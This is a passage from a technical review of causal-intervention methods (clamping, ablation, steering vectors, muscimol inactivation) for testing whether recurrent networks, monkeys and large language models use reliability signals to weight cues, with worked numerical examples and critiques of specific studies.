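A clamp can produce the expected result for the wrong reason if it pushes the network into a state that it never reaches on its own. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give an example with three hidden units. Natural inputs of class A activate one of the first two units, and those of class B activate none of the units. Adding the average difference between the classes to a class B input makes the network classify it as A. But for one of the two class B inputs, the entire effect comes from the third unit, which is inactive for every natural input, so the experiment appears to confirm a mechanism that the network doesn't use.

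This can happen even when each signal stays within its natural range. Grant and colleagues prove that swapping individual coordinates between enough pairs of natural states will produce unnatural ones, unless the natural states fill a box aligned with the coordinates. In cue combination, u1 = 4 is natural when the first population fires weakly, and strong firing is natural when u1 is low, but strong firing and u1 = 4 may never have occurred together in training.

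The experimenter can't avoid this mismatch altogether, because the test works by separating the signal from the input, but can keep it small, like the conflict between two cues. If cue 1 has a variance of 1 and cue 2 has a variance of 4, clamping u1 at 2 instead of 4 should still lower cue 1's weight from 0.8 to about 0.67. In the linear transformer, clamping λ at an extreme value such as 13n would make the multiplier −0.1, which reverses the sign of every prediction.

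Unnatural activity is not always harmful, and Grant and colleagues note that some of it may have no effect on later layers. But they also give an example of an intervention that looks harmless in one context and changes the answer in another. They recommend reporting how far the altered activity departs from natural activity and testing the intervention in several contexts. For cue weights, that means repeating a clamp at different stimulus values and gains, including cases where no change is predicted.

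### Copies, backups and counterweights

A clamp can also have too small an effect because the network has the same information elsewhere. Suppose the network averages two copies of u1, and the true variances are 1 and 4. Clamping one copy at 4 makes the average 2.5 and the weight on cue 1 about 0.62, while clamping both gives the predicted 0.5. An experimenter who found only one copy would conclude that the signal explains about 60% of the change in weight.

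Lesioning and clamping a signal can give different results when the network holds several copies of it. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) shows that if several components can each change an output on their own, inserting a new value into one of them may change the output even though removing that component does little. A lesion with no effect therefore does not show that a signal has no influence.

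Other components can also compensate within a single pass, without further training. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, examined a well-known example in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. The model reads that Mary and John went to a store and that John gave a drink to someone, and must supply the name Mary. Three attention heads, which are parallel parts of the attention mechanism, are largely responsible for producing the right name. Removing all three lowered the model's preference for that name by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads made up for most of the loss. Removing the backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

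Gong and colleagues found the backups by measuring how much more damage each head's removal did once the three main heads were gone. This ranking separated the eight known backups from other heads with a score of 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best ranking based on the intact model alone scored 0.67. When they removed other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage, the score dropped to 0.40, so the method detected backups for the three main heads and not just a general response to damage.

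Ahmad and colleagues dispute the idea that backup components switch on after a lesion. In a true-or-false task with four language models, they changed the main signal by controlled doses and measured the contributions of 81 directions in later activity. The contributions of 68 directions changed reliably and roughly linearly with the dose, and 52 of those directions opposed the main signal. On this view, an apparent backup is often a component that already opposed the signal in the intact model. Weakening the signal also weakens this opposition, so the loss looks smaller.

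The evidence for counterweights comes mostly from one task, although seven of the ten relevant heads in the GPT-2 example also followed the rule. A proportional counterweight and a backup that switches on should produce different curves in a cue-weight experiment. The counterweight would reduce the effect of every clamp and so flatten the whole curve, whereas the backup would cancel only the effects of large clamps and leave those of small ones at full strength.

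An experimenter can measure how much other components compensate for a lesion by holding them at their normal values. When Gong and colleagues did this with the heads they had identified, removing the main heads sharply reduced the preference for the correct name.

### Choosing the activity to change

In most networks, nobody knows in advance which activity corresponds to u1. Causal abstraction is a framework for testing a proposed match. In this framework, a network counts as carrying out an algorithm if changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect on the answer as changing the matching activity in the network. Here the algorithm is the weighting rule, and its variables include u1 and u2.

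The result depends on how flexible the map between the network and the algorithm is. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) shows that a sufficiently flexible nonlinear map can match an algorithm even to networks that don't solve the task. For example, if a hidden layer only copies the input spikes, a flexible map could compute the variance from those spikes and change it from 1 to 4 by replacing them with the spikes of a noisier cue. The weight would change exactly as predicted, but treating this as evidence of an uncertainty signal would be the interventional version of the readout fallacy, because the experimenter would only have changed the cue.

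Maps that are too simple can instead miss a variable that the network uses. Most methods look for a variable along a direction in activity space, which works badly if the network stores it as a magnitude. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, trained recurrent networks to repeat lists of symbols. The smallest networks, with 48 and 64 units, stored each symbol at a scale that depended on its position in the list. Swapping symbols along fixed directions succeeded at most 1% of the time, whereas swaps that allowed for scale succeeded 83% to 87% of the time. If a network codes reliability through gain or sparsity, a failed clamp along one direction may be weak evidence that the network doesn't use reliability.

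Training a direction to have a large effect introduces its own bias. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) compare learned directions with whole-state swapping, which copies all the activity at some point in the network from one input to another. In one small language model, a direction trained to change the verdict on a film review moved the final score three times as far as swapping the whole state did. To a first approximation, the effects of the parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the remaining parts have the opposite effect.

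For cue weights, a whole-state swap should use two trials with the same stimulus values but different reliability. If the swap lowers the weight on cue 1 from 0.8 to 0.5 and a learned direction lowers it to 0.2, the direction has exceeded the network's natural effect and should not count as a purer version of the signal. Tanyel and Ayvaz removed most of the excess by training the direction to match the natural effect rather than to maximize the effect.

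Changing a direction can also affect the output through a pathway that the network does not normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) suggests removing the part of the direction that has no connection to later layers and repeating the experiment with the rest. If the effect remains, an unused pathway is less likely to be the explanation.

### When the same direction carries the estimate

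Suppose a direction carries both u1 and the network's estimate of length, so that clamping u1 at 4 also adds 0.5 cm to every answer. When the steel tape reads 100 cm and the other tape reads 105 cm, the answer is 103 cm instead of 102.5 cm, and the weight on the steel tape appears to be 0.4. When the other tape reads 95 cm instead, the answer is 98 cm, and the weight appears to be 0.6. Averaging the two apparent weights gives the correct weight of 0.5. The shift can be measured directly on trials where both tapes read 100 cm, because the answer is 100.5 cm.

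Researchers who study factual knowledge in language models have a similar problem, because activity that represents a city's country may also represent its continent. *RAVEL* (2024) therefore scores an intervention both for changing the intended attribute and for leaving the others unchanged, and acknowledges that some attributes may not be fully separable. *MIB* (2025) balances its questions so that the intervention should change the answer to half of them. Replacing the full state fails this test completely because it changes everything. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) uses the same two scores, and its training data contain five questions about the intended attribute for every question about another attribute.

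A cue-weight experiment could do the same by training the direction on a mix of trials. The answer should move when the cues conflict, but not when they agree or when only one cue is present. Training only on conflict trials would favor any direction that moves the answer, however it does so.

### Doses, swaps, rescues and random directions

Clamping the signal at several values is more informative than clamping it at one. Ahmad and colleagues fitted straight lines to the effects of three doses and tested them at intermediate doses. The lines explained 65% to 91% of the variance, depending on the model, but the response levelled off beyond a full swap. The expected dose response is the curve u2/(u1 + u2) for the two-cue rule and a straight line for λ in the two-layer transformer. General damage could steadily worsen performance as the dose rises, but there is no obvious reason for it to produce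 either pattern.

An advantage of swapping values between trials is that the network itself produced every value of the signal. If cue 1's variance is 1 on one trial and 16 on another, and cue 2's is 4 on both, swapping u1 between the trials should exchange cue 1's weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The average of u1 over the two trials stays the same, so a change in its overall level can't explain the result.

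In a rescue experiment, the experimenter removes a signal and then supplies the correct value. If u1 sets the weights, supplying 1 or 16 to match each trial should restore weights of 0.8 and 0.2, respectively, while supplying 4 every time should give 0.5 on both. Comparing the two rescues distinguishes the loss of trial-by-trial information from damage that any reasonable value would repair. A successful rescue doesn't prove that the restored signal is the only cause, a limit that *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out for the related method of copying activity from an intact run into a corrupted one. A rescue can also fail even if the signal matters, since the restored value may not fit its new context.

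Pushing activity along a random direction shows how much a disturbance of the same size does by itself. In *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026), pushing activity along a learned direction reversed 78% to 99% of decisions, while a push of the same size along a random direction reversed 10% to 30%. Without this comparison, the 10% to 30% might have been mistaken for a real effect. The large push along the learned direction also acted directly on an answer's label, regardless of which option the label stood for. Averaging over swapped labels cancelled that effect and could make the intervention falsely appear to do nothing. For the same reason, an experimenter who reverses cue conflicts should report the answers for each direction of the conflict as well as the average.

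A random direction can be too weak a control, because in a large network it may miss nearly everything that later layers use. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026), random directions were almost perpendicular to the learned one and had no clear effect. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) used stricter controls, including directions computed from examples with shuffled labels and directions that disturbed unrelated outputs as much as the learned ones did. The learned directions still changed the intended behaviour substantially more than these controls. When the intervention removes activity instead of adding it, the control should remove an equal amount, as in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026).

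For a reliability signal, the experimenter could compute a control direction after shuffling the noise levels across training trials. A second control direction could track the stimulus value, which the network certainly uses. Pushing activity along the stimulus direction should move the answer by about the same amount whether or not the cues conflict, while pushing along a true reliability direction should move it in proportion to the conflict.

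## Interventions in small networks and in animals

The closest completed test of an uncertainty signal used a sequential task. In *Gated recurrence enables simple and accurate sequence prediction*, Foucault, Meyniel and Ostojic (2021) trained small recurrent networks to predict strings of 0s and 1s. They found internal activity that tracked the precision of the current prediction, then changed that activity and measured the next learning rate.

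Each string had 380 observations. A hidden probability determined how often a 1 came up, and at each step this probability had a 1 in 75 chance of jumping to a new value between 0 and 1. After every observation, the network estimated the probability that the next one would be a 1. Training used 3,200 strings and rewarded only accurate predictions, so the network never had to report an estimate of precision.

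### Why precision should set the learning rate

As in other sequential tasks, the past evidence and the new observation are the two cues. Let m be the current prediction and V the variance of the posterior over the hidden probability. The next observation has a total variance of m(1 − m). Of this, V comes from uncertainty about the hidden probability, and the rest is the chance variation that would remain if the probability were known. The Kalman formula divides the first part by the total, so apart from the small chance of a jump at the next step,

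ideal learning rate = V / (m(1 − m))

With a flat prior and two observations, both 1, the estimate is 0.75, V is 0.0375 and the learning rate is 0.2, so observing a 0 next would lower the estimate to 0.60. Fourteen 1s and four 0s also give an estimate of 0.75, but V is about 0.009 and the learning rate is 0.048, so a 0 would lower the estimate only to about 0.71.

If the hidden probability of a 1 never jumped, the learning rate would fall as observations accumulated, but jumps can make it rise again. When the probability is almost certainly 0.9, three 0s in a row have a probability of 0.001 without a jump. If the probability jumped just before them, they have an average probability of 1/4, and multiplying by the 1 in 75 chance of a jump gives 0.0033. A jump is then about three times as likely as no jump. The posterior spreads over both explanations, and the ideal learning rate rises from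 near zero to about 0.47.

Peaks in the learning rate are better evidence of reliability weighting than the prediction score, because a network with a fixed learning rate can still predict fairly well. On a scale where always answering 0.5 scores 0 and the ideal agent scores 100, the best fixed rate scored roughly 90 and the trained networks scored 99. The trained networks' learning rates peaked after jumps at the same time as the ideal agent's and almost as high.

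### Reading precision from eleven units

The networks had 11 recurrent units of a standard type called the gated recurrent unit, or GRU. A gate is a number between 0 and 1 that the network recalculates at every step and uses to multiply other activity. For each unit,

new activity = z × old activity + (1 − z) × candidate activity

where z is the gate and the candidate depends on the new observation and the other units. If a unit's activity were the estimate itself and the candidate were the observation, 1 − z would be the learning rate. Because the gate depends on other units too, a unit that carried precision could in principle control how fast a neighbour updates.

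Foucault and colleagues fitted a linear probe that predicted the ideal agent's precision from the activity of the 11 units. They defined precision as the negative logarithm of the posterior's standard deviation, which increases with inverse variance but is on a different scale. On new strings, the median correlation between the decoded and the ideal precision was 0.82. Decoded precision had a correlation of −0.79 with the next learning rate, compared with −0.88 for the ideal agent. The ideal agent's correlation is not −1 because its learning rate is a nonlinear function of precision and also depends on the prediction. With V at 0.01, the ideal rate is 0.04 for a prediction of 0.5 and 0.11 for a prediction of 0.9.

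A probe could decode some information about precision from the prediction alone, because extreme predictions tend to be more precise. With a flat prior and 18 observations, for example, the posterior's standard deviation is about 0.11 if the estimate is 0.5 but 0.07 if it is 0.9. A probe could therefore do better than chance even if the network contained no separate information about precision.

To check for this, Foucault and colleagues compared moments when different histories had led to the same prediction with different precision. In the gated networks, the activity differed along the precision direction, and the less precise states led to larger updates. In networks without gates, the activity paths largely overlapped. The mutual information between decoded precision and prediction, which is zero when one gives no information about the other, was 0.7 in the gated networks, close to the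 ideal agent's 0.6, and 5.2 in those without gates. This comparison meets part of the specificity requirement because it held the prediction, an obvious correlate of precision, fixed while precision varied. Orhan and Ma's sparsity code was never tested against that requirement.

### A push that leaves the prediction alone

The intervention had to change the decoded precision without changing the current prediction, because changing the prediction would also change the prediction error. Suppose a network has three units. The output unit receives input only from the first, and the precision probe adds the first unit's activity to twice the second's. Adding 0.2 to the first unit's activity would raise decoded precision by 0.2 but would also change the prediction. Adding 0.1 to the second unit's activity would raise decoded precision by the same amount without changing the prediction.

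The third unit affects neither readout, so the experimenter can use it to keep the size of the push constant. If every push must have a length of 0.3, a push that raises precision by 0.2 adds 0.1 to the second unit and changes the third by about 0.28 in either direction. A push that raises precision by 0.4 adds 0.2 to the second unit and changes the third by only about 0.22. Without the change to the third unit, a push that raised precision more would also disturb the network more.

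Foucault and colleagues built the same kind of push for the 11-unit networks:

1. They took the weights from the hidden units to the output unit as the prediction direction and the weights of the probe as the precision direction.
2. They removed from the precision direction whatever part of it would move the prediction.
3. They scaled the remainder to produce one of five chosen changes in decoded precision.
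4. They added a random filler that affected neither the prediction nor the decoded precision, so that every push had the same length.
5. They applied the push, gave the network the next observation in the string, and compared its learning rate with the rate at the same moment without a push.

They repeated this at 1,000 moments for each level of precision, in 20 separately trained networks of each type. In the gated networks, raising decoded precision lowered the next learning rate and lowering it raised the rate, with larger changes in precision producing larger effects.

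Each type of reduced network lacked one feature. One had no gates. Another had no lateral connections, so no unit could affect any other. In the third, the recurrent connections stayed random and only the output unit was trained. The table compares them.

| Network | Score | Mutual information between precision and prediction | Effect of the push on the learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated recurrent | 99 | 0.7 | In the predicted direction |
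| Without gates | 5.5 points lower | 5.2 | No reliable effect |
| Without lateral connections | 2.9 points lower | 1.3 | No reliable effect |
| Without recurrent training | 11.0 points lower | 1.9 | No reliable effect |

The slope relating the change in precision to the change in learning rate differed significantly between the gated networks and each of the other three types.

### How good the evidence is

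The design has several of the controls that an intervention on a weight needs. It holds the estimate and the prediction error fixed, uses several doses and keeps the total size of the disturbance constant. The comparison between a push up and an equal push down is especially well controlled, because both contain the same amount of filler. With twenty networks per type, the effect is unlikely to depend on one particular set of starting connections. In these networks, the activity that the probe identified influences the learning rate.

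It is less clear how much of the learning rate decoded precision controls, because the push steers precision without holding it fixed. Clamping decoded precision throughout a string would show whether the learning rate's peaks after jumps depend on it. If it controlled the whole adjustment, the network's score should fall from 99 towards the score of about 90 obtained with a fixed learning rate, but the peaks would survive if other activity produced most of the adjustment.

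The size of the effect could also be more informative than its direction. Because V is the square of the standard deviation, raising this logarithmic precision by 0.1 should multiply the ideal learning rate by about 0.82, and lowering it by 0.1 should multiply it by about 1.22. Foucault and colleagues tested whether the learning rate differed between successive doses and whether the slope differed between types of network. Neither test compares the slope with the ideal one, so the networks could respond in the right direction but much too weakly.

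The experiment's measure of the learning rate also has a gap. The push leaves the current prediction unchanged, but it could make the next prediction drift regardless of the observation. Suppose the prediction is 0.75 and the true learning rate is 0.2. An observation of 1 should move the prediction to 0.80, and an observation of 0 should move it to 0.60. If the push adds a drift of 0.05, the results are 0.85 and 0.65, and the apparent learning rates are 0.4 and 0.13. The effect of a drift that was always upwards would cancel out over many moments, because it lowers the apparent rate when the prediction is below 0.5, but the effect of a drift towards the nearer extreme would not.

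The experimenter could close this gap by running each pushed network twice from the same state, once with a 1 and once with a 0, and subtracting the second prediction from the first. The difference equals the learning rate, here 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.2, and the drift cancels because it is in both predictions. This is the sequential version of reversing a cue conflict. The published result probably holds without this control, because there is no obvious reason why lower precision should move predictions towards the extremes.

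The account of the experiment includes no check on whether the pushed states resemble natural ones. The random filler could make them unnatural, because it can point in nine of the network's eleven dimensions, including some that normal activity may hardly use. Swapping decoded precision between two moments with the same prediction would reduce this problem.

The lack of an effect in the reduced networks is harder to interpret than the effect in the gated ones. In the networks without gates, decoded precision carried almost no information beyond the prediction, so once the experimenters had removed the part that moved the prediction, the remaining direction may have had little to do with precision. These networks still adjusted their learning rates somewhat around jumps, so they must have used some other signal, possibly one encoded nonlinearly. The result shows that this particular linear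 signal doesn't control their updates.

Network size may also matter. An ungated network of 1,000 units scored 97.6, nearly as well as a gated network of 11 units, and extrapolation suggests that an ungated network would need more than 10,000 units to match the gated one. Foucault and colleagues ran the perturbation only on networks of 11 units, so it is unknown whether large networks, with or without gates, develop a precision signal that works the same way. A single search of arXiv found no later experiment that perturbs an uncertainty signal in other small networks, but it could easily have missed one.

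### One kind of uncertainty at a time

The task also varies the reliability of the current estimate but not, independently, that of the new observation. Given the prediction and V, the noise in the next observation is fixed at m(1 − m) − V, so the experimenter can't make one observation more reliable than another. In Orhan and Ma's tracking task, the reliability of each new observation changed too. A complete test would perturb the signals for the estimate's reliability and the observation's reliability separately. The experiment also doesn't include two cues that arrive together.

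A harder version of the task would come close to such a test. The chance of a 1 in this version depended on the previous observation, so there were two hidden probabilities, one for repeating a 0 and one for repeating a 1, and each could jump independently. New gated networks scored 98 on it. Probes decoded the two estimates with a correlation of 0.97 each and their precisions with correlations of 0.77 and 0.76, even though the output used only one estimate at a time.

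Foucault and colleagues did not perturb these networks. In such a test, lowering the decoded precision of the estimate for repeating a 1 should raise that estimate's learning rate and leave the other estimate's learning rate unchanged. If both learning rates changed, that would suggest a general signal that something has changed. Such a signal could be useful, but it couldn't set two weights independently.

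Some tasks require a general uncertainty signal. When both hidden probabilities jumped together, surprising evidence about one should also have made the other less certain. Gated networks trained on joint jumps revised their prediction for the unobserved case more than gated networks trained on independent jumps, while none of the reduced network types showed a reliable difference. Perturbing one precision signal in networks from each kind of training would show whether the network links the two uncertainties internally or produces the same behaviour some other way.

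### Silencing part of a monkey's cortex

Experimenters can also intervene in animals, though less precisely. *Causal links between dorsal medial superior temporal area neurons and multisensory heading* (Gu, DeAngelis and Angelaki, 2012) studied how monkeys judge the direction of their own motion. A monkey sat on a moving platform and reported whether it had travelled slightly left or right of straight ahead. It could use its vestibular system, a moving pattern of dots on a screen, or both. Gu and colleagues made vision less reliable by lowering the share of dots that moved together.

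They then injected muscimol, a drug that temporarily suppresses neural activity, into a brain area called MSTd. Neurons there respond to both visual and vestibular motion, but more strongly to vision. In 27 experiments on three monkeys, with two injections in each hemisphere, the visual threshold roughly tripled. The vestibular threshold rose by 11% soon after the injections and 19% twelve hours later. The threshold with both cues rose by 36% and then 44%. All three thresholds returned to normal by 36 hours, and injections of salt water did not raise them.

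The combined threshold gives a rough idea of whether the weights changed. If each sense had a threshold of 2° beforehand, since Gu and colleagues had matched them approximately, the thresholds twelve hours after the injections would be about 6° for vision and 2.4° for the vestibular sense. If the monkeys had kept weighting the two equally, their combined threshold would have risen by about 128%. Ideal reweighting would cut the weight on vision from 0.5 to 0.14 and limit the rise to about 57%. The observed rise was 44%, which rules out fixed equal weights. It is smaller than even the ideal rise, perhaps because the monkeys were not fully ideal beforehand and the figures are averages over animals.

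Relying on the vestibular sense alone would have produced a rise of about 69%, too close to the ideal figure for a rough calculation to tell them apart. Gu and colleagues therefore ran further experiments in which all the dots moved together, so that vision after inactivation was again about as reliable as the vestibular sense. Both monkeys still benefited from having two cues, although the second fell short of the ideal. The first monkey's combined threshold was 1.25°, compared with 1.50° for its better single sense and an ideal of 1.23°. The second monkey's was 1.13°, compared with 1.34° for its better single sense and an ideal of 0.98°.

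A third monkey did a cue-conflict test, in which the visual and vestibular headings differed by 3°. Before inactivation, its vestibular weight was 0.86 when 20% of the dots moved together and 0.49 when 70% did. The weights predicted from its single-cue thresholds were 0.59 and 0.31, so the monkey correctly relied more on vision when the dots were more reliable, but gave vision too little weight in both conditions. After inactivation, the predicted weights rose to 0.75 and 0.39. The measured weight rose significantly only with the more reliable dots, perhaps because the weight with the less reliable dots was already near its ceiling. The correlation between measured and predicted weights was 0.67 before inactivation and 0.69 after.

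The conflict test is the weakest part of the evidence. It consists of four experiments on one monkey, and a close correlation does not show that the weights are ideal. The inactivation also seems to have been milder than in the main experiments, since a tripled visual threshold would have raised the first predicted weight to about 0.9 instead of 0.75.

### A weaker cue or a false report of its reliability

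Silencing much of MSTd damaged a cue and did not test the signal for reliability, so the monkeys' continued ability to reweight their senses is not evidence that this signal lies elsewhere. In the pulse-counting scheme, silencing three-quarters of the steel tape's neurons cuts its 40 pulses to 10, the same number as the cloth tape's. The variance of the steel tape's estimate rises from 1 to 4 and its weight falls from 0.8 to 0.5, which is still ideal for the pulses that remain. The weights adjust without any separate signal that one tape has become less reliable.

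Clamping a reliability signal should fix the weight on vision regardless of how coherent the dots are, but leave judgements from vision alone as precise as before. Inactivating MSTd with muscimol instead greatly worsened visual judgements and left some reweighting intact, as damage to the visual cue would. The monkeys may have a separate reliability signal in another area, may have kept enough of one in the neurons that stayed active, or may not use one at all.

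Electrical stimulation of MSTd comes closer to creating a cue conflict inside the brain. Gu and colleagues passed a weak current through 150 sites in two monkeys. This shifted visual judgements towards the heading that the neurons at each site preferred, by an average of 0.89° in one monkey and 1.52° in the other. Vestibular judgements barely moved. If the current had changed only the visual estimate, dividing the shift with both cues by the shift with vision alone would give the weight on vision. The shifts with both cues were 0.27° and 0.085°, which would put that weight at about 0.30 and 0.06, well below the 0.5 expected for matched cues.

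Those figures are unlikely to be true cue weights, because the same neurons receive vestibular input and their preferences were less clear when both cues were present. Gu and colleagues think this largely explains the smaller shifts. Stimulation also changes what a cue indicates, so even an experiment without these problems would measure the cue's weight but not identify what determines it.

### When silencing an area has no effect

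*Cortical Mechanisms of Multisensory Linear Self-motion Perception* (2022) describes a 2016 experiment in which Aihua Chen and others used muscimol to silence two more areas. Silencing PIVC, which responds mainly to vestibular input, strongly impaired vestibular judgements. Silencing VIP, which responds well to both senses, had no significant effect on vestibular or visual judgements. In *Dynamics of Heading and Choice-Related Signals in the Parieto-Insular Vestibular Cortex*, Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2021) followed up the PIVC result by recording from neurons there while two monkeys judged their heading. *A Causal Role of Area hMST for Self-Motion Perception in Humans* reports that magnetic stimulation over the human counterpart of monkey area MST made heading judgements more variable, which is also consistent with damage to a cue.

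Gu and colleagues used a simulation to explain why MSTd mattered more for vision. When one simulated area supplied all the information about heading, silencing part of it raised every threshold by the same proportion, which did not happen in the monkeys. Adding a second, mostly vestibular area reproduced the pattern seen in the monkeys. If information from independent areas simply adds up, a tripled visual threshold means that the silenced neurons supplied about 89% of the visual information, and a 19% rise in the vestibular threshold means that they supplied about 30% of the vestibular information. The simulation assumed that the surviving neurons were read optimally, so the fact that it preserved cue combination is not independent evidence about how the monkeys weighted the cues.

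The lack of an effect in VIP is puzzling because activity there predicted the monkeys' choices better than activity in MSTd did. *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations* (Lakshminarasimhan, Pouget and colleagues, 2018) shows that an area can influence decisions even if silencing it does not make them less accurate. In the tape example, if someone gives the steel tape a weight of 0.6 and the cloth tape 0.4, the combined variance is 0.36 × 1 + 0.16 × 4 = 1, the same as with the steel tape alone. Removing the cloth tape would not change the error, although it influenced every answer with twice its ideal weight.

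Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues found two explanations that fit the vestibular data. If the neurons share noise in one way, the brain gives VIP slightly more weight than MSTd, although the ideal weight for VIP is about a third of MSTd's. If the noise limits how much information the areas can carry, the brain gives MSTd about 14 times the weight of VIP, while the ideal is about 9 times, though the uncertainty ranges of those two figures overlap. Recording from MSTd while VIP is silent could distinguish the explanations, because the correlation between MSTd activity and the monkey's choices should more than double under the first and stay about the same under the second.

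## Interventions on confidence in large language models

Researchers have changed how often large language models answer questions by steering the models' confidence. In separate experiments, they have changed which of two conflicting sources a model follows. Reliability weighting would connect these two effects, because a signal about a source's reliability would determine how much that source influences the answer.

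### Steering a model towards or away from answering

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave Google's open-weight model Gemma 3 27B factual questions with four possible answers and a fifth option to abstain. They instructed the model to abstain if no answer was clearly correct, although every question had a correct answer. They defined confidence in an option as the probability the model assigned to it, rescaled to match how often the model was right.

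They built a steering vector from questions that Gemma had answered correctly. For each question, they calculated

margin = probability of the best answer − probability of abstaining

They then selected 25 questions with large margins and 25 with small ones, so that answers 1 to 4 were about equally common in each group. The vector was the difference between the two groups' average hidden activity at the last position before the answer. Adding the vector should raise confidence, and subtracting it should lower confidence. Even at full strength, the vector was only 6% as large as the activity it changed.

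On 500 other questions, Gemma abstained about 28% of the time without steering. With steering, its abstention rate, averaged over layers 30 to 40, was 66.5% under the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% under the strongest push towards high confidence. Its accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 59.2% to 53.7% over the same range.

This is good evidence that the altered activity affects whether Gemma answers. It can't show how Gemma weights its inputs, because the questions came with no second source to weigh against the model's memory.

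Confidence in a final answer could also affect whether a model abstains without affecting how it weights its sources of evidence. A carpenter who combines the two tapes gets an estimate of 101 cm with a variance of 0.8, and might use that variance to decide whether to cut the wood or measure again. Making the carpenter more confident would make cutting more likely, but the estimate would still be 101 cm and the weights on the tapes would still be 0.8 and 0.2.

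A vision-language model that adds up evidence for two answers can also become more confident without any change in the relative influence of text and image. If the text contributes 3 to the log-odds and the image contributes −2, the total is 1, a 73% preference for the text's answer. Doubling both contributions raises the preference to 88%, so the model would abstain less often.

### Does the vector isolate confidence?

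Gemma's average confidence was 0.64 in its answer and 0.12 in abstaining in the group with large margins, compared with 0.29 and 0.27 in the group with small margins. Confidence in abstaining therefore accounts for 0.15 of the 0.50 difference in margin (30%). Gemma had nearly abstained on the questions in the small-margin group, so the vector may partly capture a readiness to abstain. It may even capture a tendency to output the number 5, which always stood for abstention in these prompts. Balancing answers 1 to 4 does not control for that tendency.

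Kumaran and colleagues found that steering raised confidence in the best answer and lowered confidence in abstaining, which they interpret as a redistribution of confidence. But some redistribution is unavoidable because the probabilities must add up to 1. Without steering, the best answer averaged 0.37 and abstaining averaged 0.25. If steering only made the number 5 (the abstain option) less likely, cutting its probability to 0.10, the other probabilities would grow in proportion and the best answer's would rise to 0.37 × 0.90 / 0.75 = 0.44. Gemma would appear more confident in its answer even though the evidence for that answer had not changed.

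Their mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the intervention's effect passes through particular intermediate steps, has a similar problem. They considered two steps. The first was a change in the margin, which they treat as a change in confidence. The second was a change in the decision rule, meaning how likely Gemma was to abstain at a given level of confidence in its best answer. They attribute 67.1% of the effect to the first and 26.2% to the second, and conclude that steering works mainly through confidence. They also found a direct effect equal to about 39% of the total. The three shares add up to more than 100% because, as they acknowledge, the effects are not additive in a logistic model.

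The more serious difficulty is that the margin practically determines the outcome. Gemma always gave its most probable option, so it abstained whenever the margin was negative. If a question's margin starts at 0.12, any intervention that lowers it by more than 0.12 makes Gemma abstain, whatever else it changes in the model. A vector that only made the number 5 more likely would also affect abstention through the margin, and the analysis would count its effect as a change in confidence. Kumaran and colleagues controlled for question difficulty, but that doesn't help here.

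Other results make it unlikely that the number 5 explains everything. Each 0.1 rise in Gemma's confidence in its chosen answer, measured before abstention was an option, predicted about 43% lower odds of later abstaining. A linear probe on hidden activity at the position used for steering explained 58% of the variance in this earlier confidence. The activity there therefore contains information about confidence, whether or not the steering vector isolates it. A cleaner experiment would build the vector from activity recorded before abstention was an option, then vary which number stands for abstention.

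### Signals that control stated confidence

A model can also state its confidence in words, and the signals that control these reports may have no effect on the answers. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, gave Gemma a question and its own earlier answer, then asked for a confidence rating. Steering at either the line break after the answer or the colon just before the rating changed the rating. Replacing the activity at the line break in a high-confidence question with activity from a low-confidence question also lowered the rating, more than a swap between two high-confidence questions did.

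A language model processes text from left to right, so activity after an answer cannot influence it. In one experiment, steering just before the answer changed abstention. In the other, steering at the same position had no effect on the confidence rating. The experiments used different questions and vectors, but the contrast suggests that abstention and stated confidence depend on partly different signals.

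Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, found an even clearer separation in Qwen2.5-7B, where the direction that best predicted how often the model answered a question correctly was almost perpendicular to the one that best predicted its stated confidence. Steering stated confidence raised Mistral-7B's average confidence rating on mathematics problems from 23% to 99%, in prompts that asked for a rating but not a solution. A researcher who looks for a reliability signal by asking a model how confident it is could therefore find a direction that controls stated confidence but has little to do with accuracy.

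### Changing which source a model follows

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Steering Modality Preferences in Multi-modal LLMs*, steered vision-language models towards either an image or a text that conflicted with it. They recorded hidden activity with instructions to answer from the text and with instructions to answer from the image, and used the average difference between the two as the steering vector. Steering towards the text raised the share of answers that followed it from 35.4% to 63.6% in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and steering towards the image raised the share that followed the image from 15.3% to 48.1% in Qwen2-VL-7B.

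This vector captures a preference for one kind of source. Every model could answer more than 95% of the questions from either source alone, so neither source was unreliable, and the instructions specified which source to use without describing its quality. The intervention was also very large, because the scaling formula makes the vector about as long as the hidden activity itself. It may therefore have put the models into states they never reach on their own.

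A further measurement could confirm that the vector changes only a preference. In the earlier study of relative uncertainty, Zhang and colleagues found that models follow the text less often as it becomes more uncertain relative to the image, and tasks from this benchmark showed the same pattern. If steering changes only a preference, it should shift the curve of text-following against relative uncertainty sideways, moving the balance point. Clamping a signal of relative uncertainty should instead flatten the curve.

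*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian et al., 2026) tested ten vision-language models on pictures of objects in unusual colours, such as a blue banana. When a model wrongly answered "yellow", its hidden activity distinguished the blue banana from a normal one about as clearly as when it answered "blue". The paper concludes that the models see the colour but fail to use it. Across models, the best predictor of success was how far the score for "blue" exceeded the score for "yellow" in the final layer. This result is nearly circular, because the paper counted a trial as a success when "blue" had the higher score there.

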